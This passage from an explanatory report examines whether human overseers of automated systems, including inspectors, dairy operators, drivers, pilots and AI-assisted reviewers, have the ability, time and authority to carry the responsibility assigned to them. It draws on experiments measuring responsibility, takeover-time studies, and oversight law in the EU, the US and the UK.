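- H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of action z. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain result has an entropy of 0.
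- The vertical bar means "once the following are known".

The result lies between 0, where the machine's values completely determine the action, and 1, where the action does not depend on them at all. For an alarm that is either on or off, and a person who makes the final choice, the formula becomes simpler:

Resp = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] ÷ H(X)

Here Y is the alarm's signal, X is the person's choice, and H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two together.

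### An inspector and a red light

Suppose 40% of a factory's products are defective. A machine shows a red light for items it classifies as defective and a green light for the rest, and it is right 87% of the time. An inspector also looks at each item and would be right 69% of the time without the machine. The inspector then presses "accept" or "reject", and the machine can't block either choice. Shipping a defective item is a worse mistake than scrapping a good one.

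After a red light, the item is defective with a probability of 82%. The inspector should therefore accept it only if it looks exceptionally good, and such items are rare. A perfectly rational inspector would deal with 1,000 items roughly like this:

| Light | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 417 | 8 | 425 |
| Green | 8 | 567 | 575 |

The lights and the inspector's choices each have an entropy of 0.984 bits, because both split 425 to 575. Their joint entropy is 1.102 bits. The inspector's share is therefore (1.102 − 0.984) ÷ 0.984 = 0.12, or 12%.

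The inspector has full authority over all 1,000 items but departs from the machine's classification on only 16, and is correct on only about nine of those. The share is low because the inspector seldom has information that outweighs the machine's classification, not because the inspector lacks authority.

Douer and Meyer applied the same reasoning to a weapon that classifies objects as targets while a human makes the final decision. They measure accuracy by sensitivity, or how far apart the readings for targets and other objects are, relative to their random variation. In their example, the human's share of the responsibility falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. The calculation assumes that the human knows how good the machine is and that the two rely on independent information.

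### What people did and what they felt

Real inspectors are not perfectly rational. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) gave the inspection task to 60 students, who judged by height whether each rectangle they saw came from a taller, defective batch or a shorter, intact one. Half had an easy version of the task and half a hard one. Every student completed 100 trials with an accurate machine and 100 with a less accurate one, and the researchers scored the last 50.

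In a second experiment, 30 other students did the hard version with two accurate machines. One used the same weighting of mistakes as the students. The other was weighted so heavily toward avoiding missed defects that it showed red for 80% of the items.

After using each machine, the students rated their own contribution from 1 to 7. The accuracy figures in the table are for a person or a machine working alone.

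| Student's accuracy | Machine | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 69% (second experiment) | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 69% (second experiment) | Accurate, very cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

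Across the six rows, the calculated and measured shares correlate at 0.98, and the measured and felt shares at 0.94. The model therefore ranks the arrangements well, but its values can be far off. In the two rows where the machine was much better than the student, the measured share was more than three times the calculated one.

The students in those rows trusted themselves too much. Their average thresholds imply that they overrode the machine on about one item in ten, but the ideal rate was about one in sixty. As a result, student and machine together did worse than the machine would have done alone. A designer who saw only the 46% might conclude that the inspectors had meaningful control, although many of their interventions were mistakes.

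"Felt contribution" is also narrower than a feeling of responsibility, because it was measured by asking the students how much they had relied on the machine. They were asked separately whether a human using the system remains responsible. When the less accurate students used the accurate machine, their answers to that question averaged 4.3 out of 7, although their calculated share was only 12%.

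### A false alarm at a dairy

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor indicates that one of 30 milk containers is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and indicates that a full container is empty. If the operator flushes it, the detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can instead leave the control room, climb the container and look inside. If the container is empty, that check wastes 15 minutes of production, worth 750 shekels.

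The alerts are right 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty with 90% accuracy. Even when an operator suspects a false alert, there is a 99.775% chance that the container is empty. In that case, checking wastes an average of 748 shekels, while flushing costs an average of 11 shekels in ruined milk. A rational operator therefore always follows the alert, so the operator's calculated share of responsibility is zero.

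The researchers then described a case to five people at the dairy in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The dairy's control-room operator thought the operator in the case bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor thought the operator was fully responsible, and the chief financial officer, the quality manager and a production worker largely agreed. In another case, an operator doubted an alert, checked it and found it was genuine. The supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker held the operator responsible for the delay. This is close to Woods's double bind, because the operator risked blame both for trusting the machine and for checking it. The researchers call these answers anecdotal, and five people are too few to show how common such views are.

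The managers also had a point, because the calculation leaves out information the operator could have obtained. In the first case, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full container normally lasts about four hours, so the "empty" alert was much more likely to be false than the average alert. The operator could have called the supervisor, as the managers said. A designer could instead show on the screen when each container was last filled. The operator's share would then be above zero, because the operator would have information that the sensor lacked.

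### Contribution is only part of responsibility

Douer and Meyer's share measures causal responsibility, not duty or blame. Even as a measure of contribution, it can mislead in both directions.

Someone who ignored the light and tossed a coin for every item would score 100%, because the choices would be independent of the machine. At the other extreme, if a machine orders an emergency stop in half of all cases and is wrong once in 10,000, a human supervisor who catches every error has a share of only about 0.15%, even if each catch saves a life. Entropy depends on how often the human changes the outcome, not on what is at stake.

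A low score is therefore a reason to investigate. If a design assigns the operator full responsibility but the operator's score is near zero, the team needs to identify the rare cases in which the operator is supposed to affect the outcome, then test whether the operator can recognise them. If there are no such cases, someone else should carry the responsibility.

The score also averages over many decisions, but blame is usually for a single decision. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* adds two measures for a single past event. The first compares the person's final estimate of the situation with an estimate based only on the machine's information and one based only on the person's own information. The closer the final estimate is to the machine-based one, the smaller the person's share of responsibility.

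The second measures how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew:

reasonableness = e^(U(chosen action) − U(best action))

U is the expected benefit of an action minus its expected cost. The best action scores 1, and worse actions score closer to 0. This separates the question of how much the operator contributed from whether the operator acted sensibly, which the managers at the dairy treated as one. But the score depends on the units. Climbing up to check has an expected loss 737 shekels greater than flushing, which gives a score of practically zero when measured in shekels and 0.48 in thousands of shekels. An analyst has to choose the scale before using the score to judge anyone.

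### How long drivers need

The ResQu model also leaves out time, which people often lack. Researchers have studied this most closely in cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles about such takeovers and defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

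One analysis covered 520 takeover cases from the literature. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and van Lint's team identified 23 factors that affect the time, including what the driver was doing beforehand and how urgent the situation was. A minority of drivers take much longer than average.

A driver who has begun to steer may still not have the car under control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports that drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to react to a takeover request. After pressing the takeover button, they needed another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control. Some regained it almost at once, but the slowest took 21.20 seconds.

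According to Liang and colleagues, giving drivers more time to take over from the car helps only up to a point, and drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long a particular driver will need in the current situation and add a margin. The design then depends on the car estimating the driver's ability accurately.

### Errors that come without a warning

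Drivers face a harder task when the car makes a mistake without prompting them to take over. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) tested 32 drivers in a simulator. The car steered itself faultlessly for almost nine kilometres, then drifted across the centre line in a bend, towards an oncoming vehicle. The researchers copied this fault from test drives of two production systems. A warning appeared about a third of a second after the car crossed the line, earlier than in the real cars.

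One driver was steering by hand at the time. The other 31 ended up in the oncoming lane and spent an average of 1.9 seconds there. Twenty-nine had their hands off the wheel, which the system allowed for up to 15 seconds at a time. The drivers were watching the road, and the researchers had given them nothing else to do. But the car had steered through every earlier bend, so they had no clear sign that this one would be different until the car reached the line.

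In the other test, the car braked for an obstacle that did not exist while a truck followed close behind. The driver could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator.

| Driver's response | Number of drivers |
|---|---|
| Pressed the accelerator | 7 |
| Put a foot on the accelerator but did not press it | 9 |
| Pressed the brake | 7 |
| Did nothing | 9 |

Half of the drivers had experience with such systems and had read a sheet, based on real car manuals, that explained how to cancel the braking. They did no better than the others. A reviewer who checked only for an override and instructions would have found both, yet 25 of the 32 drivers failed to use the override.

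In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used two production cars to recreate two real accidents on a test track, one in a sharp bend and one at roadworks. Neither car issued a takeover request in any run, though both sometimes gave other warnings. The researchers concluded that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds to take over steering and 4.12 seconds to take over braking. Those figures come from two young, experienced drivers who knew the test procedure, so many ordinary drivers probably need longer.

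### From a measured time to a pass mark

Such measurements can become a test that a design either passes or fails. For each situation, the team works out the time available, from the moment the person could first know that action is needed until the last moment when it would still help. Next, it measures the time that people need. The design passes if a required proportion of users, chosen in advance, need no more time than they have:

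share of users with (time needed ≤ time available) ≥ required share

Uber's test car in Tempe, with its one-second delay, would probably have failed a test of whether its operator could carry the responsibility assigned to them. According to Paula and colleagues, a surprised driver in an ordinary car takes 0.8 to 1.3 seconds just to start braking in an urgent situation, so one second would have been too short for many operators even with an alert.

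The required share matters because an average doesn't show how many people fail. Paula and colleagues found that steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds, compared with the 0.6 to 1.2 seconds that accident experts assume for manual driving. They recommend warning drivers at least 1.74 seconds before the car reaches its limit. But they calculated the 1.18 to 1.74 second range by adding up confidence intervals for averages, so it shows how precisely they know the average, not how much drivers differ.

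The average total reaction time was 1.46 seconds. If the parts of the reaction vary independently and follow a bell curve, the reported spread implies that about a quarter of drivers would need more than 1.74 seconds. Covering 99% of drivers would take about 2.4 seconds. These estimates apply only to people like those tested, who were aged 24 to 46. The researchers excluded anyone over 55 because older people tend to react more slowly.

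It is much easier to show with a small trial that a design fails than that it works. None of the 31 drivers kept the car in its lane, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten similar drivers would manage it. In HAVEit's first experiment, all eight drivers in the automated group took over without a critical situation, but that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of drivers succeed, a team would need to test 299 drivers and have all of them take over in time.

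The same approach works for reviewers. A hospital could require that staff catch 95% of the serious errors in automated messages while working at the pace the job demands, and plant errors to test this. It would also have to count how often staff "correct" messages that were already right, since the overconfident inspectors lowered the accuracy of the whole system.

### Choosing from what the AI leaves open

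An overseer may have enough time to decide but few options to choose from. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone. The drone ran into trouble on each of ten flights, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system greyed out the actions it considered unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. It never removed the right answer on the first nine flights, and on the last flight every action led to a crash.

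People with only one available action made better and faster decisions. Those with two or four did no better than those with all six. The AI's help therefore improved accuracy only when it left people a single action to accept or reject.

After the crash, people who had only one action felt less responsible than those with more, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. A company could therefore keep its overseers feeling responsible by leaving a second button on the screen, even if the button did not make the system safer. The researchers warn against such pseudo-choices and say that if an AI left a person one suitable and one unsuitable action, it would be unreasonable to hold that person responsible for the result.

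The participants were not trained overseers, and nobody could get hurt. The simulated AI was never wrong about which actions to remove, so the experiment does not show how often people would notice a bad recommendation. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites earlier research in which people came to rely too heavily on algorithmic advice even though they kept formal authority over the decision. That research dates from 2019 to 2021, so it is weak evidence of how well people review the output of much more capable systems.

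### Who gets the blame

The people who restricted the drone overseers' choices had little reason to blame them for having no choice, but outsiders may be less forgiving. For *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) recruited 250 licensed drivers online and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read about one crash in which a car had driven itself without trouble for a long time, then suddenly asked the driver to take over, and the driver failed to do so. The versions differed in whether the driver had been watching the road, distracted briefly or distracted for longer, and in whether the distraction was deliberate, such as choosing a podcast, or unintended, such as daydreaming about a holiday.

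Participants rated how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were, each from 0 to 100. In the statistical model, the baseline ratings were about 78 for the driver, 23 for the manufacturer and 13 for the car. Distraction added about 10 points to the driver's rating. The length of the distraction made no clear difference, and neither did whether the driver had chosen it.

Participants rated distracted drivers as less able to take over. But people who thought the driver less able neither blamed the driver less nor shifted blame to the manufacturer. Beckers and colleagues found that public opinion did not follow the balance between ability and responsibility that Flemisch's group had proposed.

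Blaming a driver who chose to read the news is defensible, as is blaming a drunk driver. Blaming a driver whose mind wandered is much harder to defend, because long periods of monitoring tend to cause mind-wandering and nobody decides to do it. But the participants had not read about this effect, and most never or rarely drove cars with such automation. The researchers don't know whether people who knew more would judge differently. Reading a short story about a crash is also different from serving on a jury.

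### How a formal role hides the mismatch

Many participants explained their ratings by saying that the driver had chosen to use the car, had agreed to supervise it and should have known what the manual required. Beckers and colleagues also cite studies of fully automated cars with no steering wheel or pedals, in which people shifted the blame to the car or its maker. The public can tell from a steering wheel who was supposed to act, but not whether that person had time to do so, which helps explain how moral crumple zones form.

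Designers can make the same mistake, because assigning a formal role makes the allocation look complete. If a team writes "operator approves" in its function allocation table, the table shows a responsible person with the authority to say no, but not how often that person would have good reason to.

In one version of Douer and Meyer's weapon, nothing fires until the operator approves. In another, the weapon fires unless the operator stops it. The operator's share of responsibility in the *ResQu* model is the same in both versions, because the operator has the same information and makes the same choice, though governments and campaigners often treat the difference as important. The versions do differ when time matters, because if the operator is too slow, the attack goes ahead only in the second.

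Focusing on the operator can also hide other people's lack of control. *The Illusion of Opting* argues for asking whether people can understand, question and influence decisions made about them, as well as whether the judge, doctor or recruiter making those decisions exercises good judgement with AI support.

### What a simulator trial cannot show

Simulator trials use real people, so they avoid the main weakness of simulated pilots, who never forget a check. But the trials last minutes or hours, while the jobs they represent last years. Douer and Meyer kept their sessions short so that students would not get tired, which made the measurements cleaner but removed fatigue, one of the main reasons monitoring fails. The driving experiment by Paula and colleagues took about an hour per person. Their paper cites a long-term study in which drivers took their hands off the wheel more often as they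 got used to the system, so a new driver in a simulator may be more careful than the same driver six months later.

Crash reports also link low-level automation with distracted driving. In *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*, which covers 2015 to 2025, distracted driving made up 28.7% of the contributing factors in crashes of cars with low-level automation and 9.8% in crashes of other vehicles. Automation may not explain the whole gap, because journalists may be more likely to report distraction when a car was partly driving itself, and drivers who buy such cars may differ from others.

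Skill is also hard to test in one session, because participants arrive with skill from driving, flying or reviewing by hand. Bainbridge was concerned that people would lose that skill after the machine had done the work for years. To measure the loss, researchers would have to retest the same people after long periods of using the automation, and by then the system would usually be in service.

Rare errors are the hardest to reproduce. The dairy's 30 containers produce nearly 3,900 genuine alerts for every false one. An experimenter who kept that ratio would have to run the control room for ten months to see how operators handled ten false alerts. If the experimenter put ten false alerts into one afternoon, the operators would soon learn to distrust the sensor, and the trial would measure how well people catch errors they have come to expect.

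Simulators can also distort takeover times. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases recorded by four car manufacturers, less than half the average in the research literature. The drivers and situations may have differed too, so the gap does not prove that people react faster on real roads. But a team that took its pass mark from one set of figures and its measurements from the other could wrongly approve or reject a design.

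## Legal and certification duties to show the match before use

A design team that sets its own pass mark can lower it as launch approaches, unless someone outside the team can refuse the product. Some laws now let regulators do so over parts of the match between ability, authority, control and responsibility. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and US aviation law require companies to check that people can do the job a design gives them. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act instead removes both the driving task and responsibility for it from the person in the driving seat. All three laws had been enacted by the end of 2026, but several of their central duties did not yet apply.

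### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Providers can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties to the people who oversee the system.

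| What the Act requires | Who must provide it | Closest concept |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | Provider | Ability |
| Overseers can interpret the output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Provider | Ability |
| Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | Provider | The means to use authority |
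| Overseers can intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Provider | The means to exercise control |
| Overseers have the necessary competence and training | Deployer | Ability |
| Overseers have the necessary authority | Deployer | Authority |
| Overseers have the necessary support | Deployer | Ability, through resources |
| Particular people have the task of oversight | Deployer | Assigned responsibility |

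Authority appears on both sides because both parties must supply it. The provider of a hiring system can build a button that overrules the system's scores, but only the employer can allow a recruiter to press it without asking a supervisor. An employer would breach Article 26 if it made recruiters responsible for oversight but forbade them to overrule the scores.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions time. A recruiter with 400 recorded interviews to review in a day may have training, permission and working controls, and still be unable to assess the candidates. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough hours for the work, but Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and Article 26 lets deployers organise their own staff. Neither article sets a share of errors that overseers must catch or requires anyone to test whether they catch them.

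The text has a similar gap on control. It requires that an overseer be able to intervene, but not that the intervention come soon enough to change the outcome.

Neither article covers retrospective responsibility. A deployer that gives oversight to untrained staff can be fined, but neither article protects the untrained employee from blame for what they approved. The Act does give the deployer a duty that matches its power. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

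Article 14 has a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each verify a match before a deployer acts on it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own compliance before putting the system on the market, so what it has to show depends heavily on the technical standards it follows. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has clauses on several of the missing items: the overseer's reaction timeframe, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.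 DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, so the wording may still change.

Official guidance is also incomplete, and it does not bind the courts. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk but leave explanation of the requirements to later guidelines.

The Act's high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The August 2026 text on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the duty to assign oversight to competent,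 trained and authorised people kept its wording. For products such as medical devices and lifts, the EU can limit the Act's application where the sector's own law has similar requirements, so some designers may have to follow that law instead.

### Pilot response times after the 737 MAX

The AI Act was written for systems of every kind. The US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in reaction to one assumption Boeing had made about how pilots would respond to MCAS. That Act became law on 27 December 2020 and addresses both the time pilots need to respond and the information they get.

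The provision on pilot response time is now in Title 49 of the U.S. Code. It covers new and amended designs for airliners with at least 30 seats and their cargo versions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, may not certify such a design unless the manufacturer shows that it used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. The manufacturer must base those assumptions on "test data, analysis, or other technical validation methods" and take account of the scientific consensus among human-factors experts.

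This comes close to requiring a comparison of the time needed with the time available, but it has two weaknesses. The word "or" allows a manufacturer to rely on analysis without testing any pilots in a simulator. The ban also begins only on the day after the FAA issues regulations based on an expert review of assumptions about pilots, and the notes in the U.S. Code require only those regulations that the FAA considers necessary for safety. If the FAA decided that none were necessary, the ban would never begin.

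Congress required that expert review to examine the time pilots need when a failure sets off several alerts that may conflict, as happened to the Lion Air crew. The review also had to consider how pilots' competence and training differ around the world, since manufacturers sell the same aircraft to airlines everywhere.

The duties to provide information apply regardless of the review. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew, including the ways it can fail. The FAA must ensure that the flight manual describes the system and tells the crew what to do if it operates incorrectly. This requirement targets omissions like Boeing's, which left MCAS out of its manuals. A company that knowingly violates these rules risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*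 (2024), the FAA proposed detailed regulations for the manufacturers' duties.

Congress also set a rule to reduce confusion from simultaneous alarms. Since 27 December 2022, the FAA may not certify a new airliner design unless its alerting system separates warnings from cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to deal with first. Designs are exempt if their makers applied for certification before 27 December 2020. The 737 MAX has a separate deadline. Starting three years after the FAA certifies the largest version, the 737-10, nobody may fly a 737 MAX without approved safety enhancements.

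In another provision, Congress told the FAA to write regulations by December 2022 for manufacturers modifying existing airliners. These must require the manufacturer to assess each significant design change during development, allowing for realistic pilot response times, update the assessment after later changes, and hand over the underlying data and assumptions. The FAA published a final rule on safety assessments, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in August 2024. On its *Certification Reform Efforts* page, it says it is expanding its evaluation of manufacturers' assumptions about people, including pilot response times.

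### What counts as evidence about a pilot

A regulator that requires realistic assumptions about pilots needs a way to check them. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA first develop "robust tools and methods" for validating such assumptions, and then write those methods into its rules. The order matters because Boeing had based its assumption about MCAS on existing FAA guidance, as the NTSB pointed out, so better compliance with that guidance would not have solved the problem.

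The science was at an early stage when the law passed. In February 2021, Abbott (2021), the FAA's chief adviser on flight-deck human factors, reported in *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities* that the agency was starting a review of the literature on how quickly pilots respond to alerts. She also listed recommendations that outside panels had made after the crashes, including re-examining the use of three seconds as the response time for certain trim problems, and testing several failures together with trained pilots who resemble those who will fly the aircraft.

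Choosing those pilots is hard because a test pilot who knows that a failure is coming will probably react faster than an airline pilot near the end of a night flight. The manufacturers' association GAMA says in *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation* that existing industry guidance lacks detailed criteria for choosing a representative group. Its working group on the MAX reports made 15 recommendations, on topics including response time and representative pilots (GAMA, 2023). The FAA has acted on part of this problem, and the evaluations it uses to set training requirements must now include airline pilots of varying experience from US and foreign carriers, according to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*.

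A trial with suitable pilots can still produce poor evidence if the manufacturer influences it. The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The results of such a test would count as "test data" under the statute, but reviewers also need to know who briefed the pilots and what the pilots heard beforehand.

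### The UK takes driving away from the driver

HAVEit's designers could redesign the car, but the law required them to keep its emergency override. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which received royal assent on 20 May 2024, changes the law for Great Britain.

Under the Act, the government authorises a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road ready to step in. Each authorised car has a company, the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how it drives. That company must be of good repute, have sound finances and be capable of meeting its obligations, so the party that takes on the responsibility must show that it is able to fulfil it. The driving standard comes from a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

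While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. They remain responsible for insurance, the car's condition and children's seat belts, which they can manage without watching the road. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

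The car can issue a transition demand, which requires the user-in-charge to take over within a set period. When that period ends, so does the immunity, and the user-in-charge is responsible for the driving again. The Act therefore requires that the user can perceive the demand, that the period is long enough to prepare and take control, and that the car copes safely if nobody responds. Some vehicles will have no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must deal with problems during the journey.

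Most of this still needs detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government announced that it would permit small commercial pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026, and it planned to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027. It called for evidence on the safety principles in summer 2025 and on the wider regulatory framework, including authorisation, in December 2025. On that timetable, no private driver could yet rely on the immunity at the end of 2026.

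### A Tesla driver and a Florida jury

Most partly automated cars need a driver to watch constantly, so they fall outside the UK scheme and the driver remains responsible. When such a car crashes, a court may divide the responsibility years later, and *Benavides v. Tesla* is the best-known example.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

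Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had pressed the pedal and taken his eyes off the road. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let Autopilot operate on roads it was not designed for and had led drivers to expect too much of it. These are accusations that Tesla violated the consistency principle by giving the car authority beyond its ability and misinforming the driver about that ability.

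In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

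The percentages look like the division of responsibility that Flemisch's group marked with an R on its diagram, but the jury set them more than six years after the crash. That was too late for McGee to learn what Tesla would be responsible for, or for Tesla to use them in deciding how to restrict Autopilot. They also apply only to the facts of this case. Another jury could reach 90 and 10 for a driver who pressed no pedal, or the reverse. The punitive damages probably influence designers more than the percentages do, because they made up more than four-fifths of what Tesla was ordered to pay.

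### Does requiring an overseer make things worse?

The AI Act and the US aviation rules keep a responsible human in place and are meant to equip that person for the job. The best-known case against relying on this approach is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and compared the policies' assumptions with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies assign them.

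Green also argues that such a policy can do harm by reassuring everyone. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can point to the official who has the final say, which makes it harder for critics to object. When the algorithm fails, the official takes the blame in place of the agency's leaders and the vendor. This is Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the law now requires a human to be there. *State v. Loomis* (2016) shows the appeal of such reassurance. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, with written warnings about its limits, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. Neither the defendant nor the judge could inspect how the program weighed its inputs.

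*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticizes Article 14 of the Act for relying on oversight to reduce risks without evidence that oversight works.

Defenders of the Act can reasonably point out that Article 14 requires that people can *effectively* oversee the system, so on a strict reading a provider could not lawfully sell one that nobody can oversee. The Act also has separate requirements, such as those for accuracy and risk management, and treats oversight as a protection against the risks that remain. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so a company cannot escape the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer. EU data protection law is weaker on this point, because its restriction on solely automated decisions stops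 applying once a person is meaningfully involved.

The first of these answers depends on what "effectively" comes to mean. Green's objection stands if a provider can meet the requirement with a stop button and a training course, but much of it no longer applies if the provider has to plant errors and show that reviewers working at normal speed catch most of them. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and to submit it to public review before they adopt the algorithm. The US rule on pilot response times is closer to Green's proposal than Article 14 is, despite the loophole for analysis.

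His evidence that people miss an algorithm's errors is stronger than his evidence that oversight policies lead agencies to adopt bad systems. Experiments can measure how often people miss errors. The second claim is much harder to establish because nobody can observe which systems an agency would have rejected if it could not cite a human overseer.

### Does moving the responsibility solve it?

The UK approach doesn't rely on vigilance that people don't have, and it places responsibility on the company, which can change the software in every car at once. A user-in-charge who is reading a book when the car runs a red light has done nothing wrong, and the company has a reason to find out why it happened.

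Under the Act, regulators can fine the company, or take the feature off the road by suspending or withdrawing the company's authorisation. Giving false safety information or withholding it is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. These measures respond to the possible objection that a company may treat penalties as a cost of doing business and that a bereaved family may find nobody to hold to account. The powers still depend on a regulator with enough expertise to notice that something is wrong.

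A more serious difficulty is where the Act draws the line between self-driving and supervised systems. Suppose two companies sell equally capable software. One seeks authorisation and accepts responsibility for the driving. The other tells its customers to watch the road at all times, so they stay responsible. The second approach is cheaper for the company, but it gives customers the job that people do worst. The Act makes it an offence to market a supervised system in a way that could confuse people into thinking the car drives itself. That helps with misleading advertisements, but it does little for a driver who has read and understood the manual and then seen the car handle every bend for six months. Only the first strategy is available for that driver, apart from whatever a jury later decides.

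Moving the responsibility doesn't remove the need to measure people's ability to take over, because the user-in-charge becomes responsible again when the transition period ends. Regulators will have to approve its length, and a period based on average takeover times would make slower drivers responsible before they could take control.

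## Mismatches that appear only after deployment

When a regulator approves a transition period, or a firm sets a pass mark for its reviewers, it judges the design as it is at the time. The people, workload and software then change, often without anyone deciding to alter the design. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research on people working with AI in fields from journalism to defence, and sorts the failures by when they arise. Some start when tasks are first divided, while others develop only over long use. The review doesn't measure how common the failures are, and its model of how one failure leads to another still needs testing.

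### How a sound design drifts

Suppose the law firm's contract assistant passed every check before the firm adopted it. The paralegals caught enough planted errors while working at a realistic pace, had permission to change any suggestion, and were responsible for what they approved.

A year later, they have read thousands of the assistant's suggestions and drafted hardly any clauses themselves. Bainbridge expected skills to decay when people don't use them. Ahmed and colleagues also describe people losing confidence in their own expertise because the machine's conclusions look logical and well supported. A paralegal might then notice a bad clause and approve it anyway. Their ability has fallen, but authority and responsibility have stayed the same.

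A heavier workload can have the same effect without any loss of skill. If the firm tested its paralegals at 20 clauses an hour and then takes on 50% more work with the same staff, the time for each clause falls from three minutes to two. Uber made a similar change when it cut its test-car crews from two people to one. Staffing plans also tend to leave out the work of resolving ambiguities and fixing poor communication between people and machines, which Ahmed and colleagues call invisible labour. Some remedies add to the workload. Detailed explanations of an AI system's output can overwhelm the people they are meant to help, who then accept the output uncritically.

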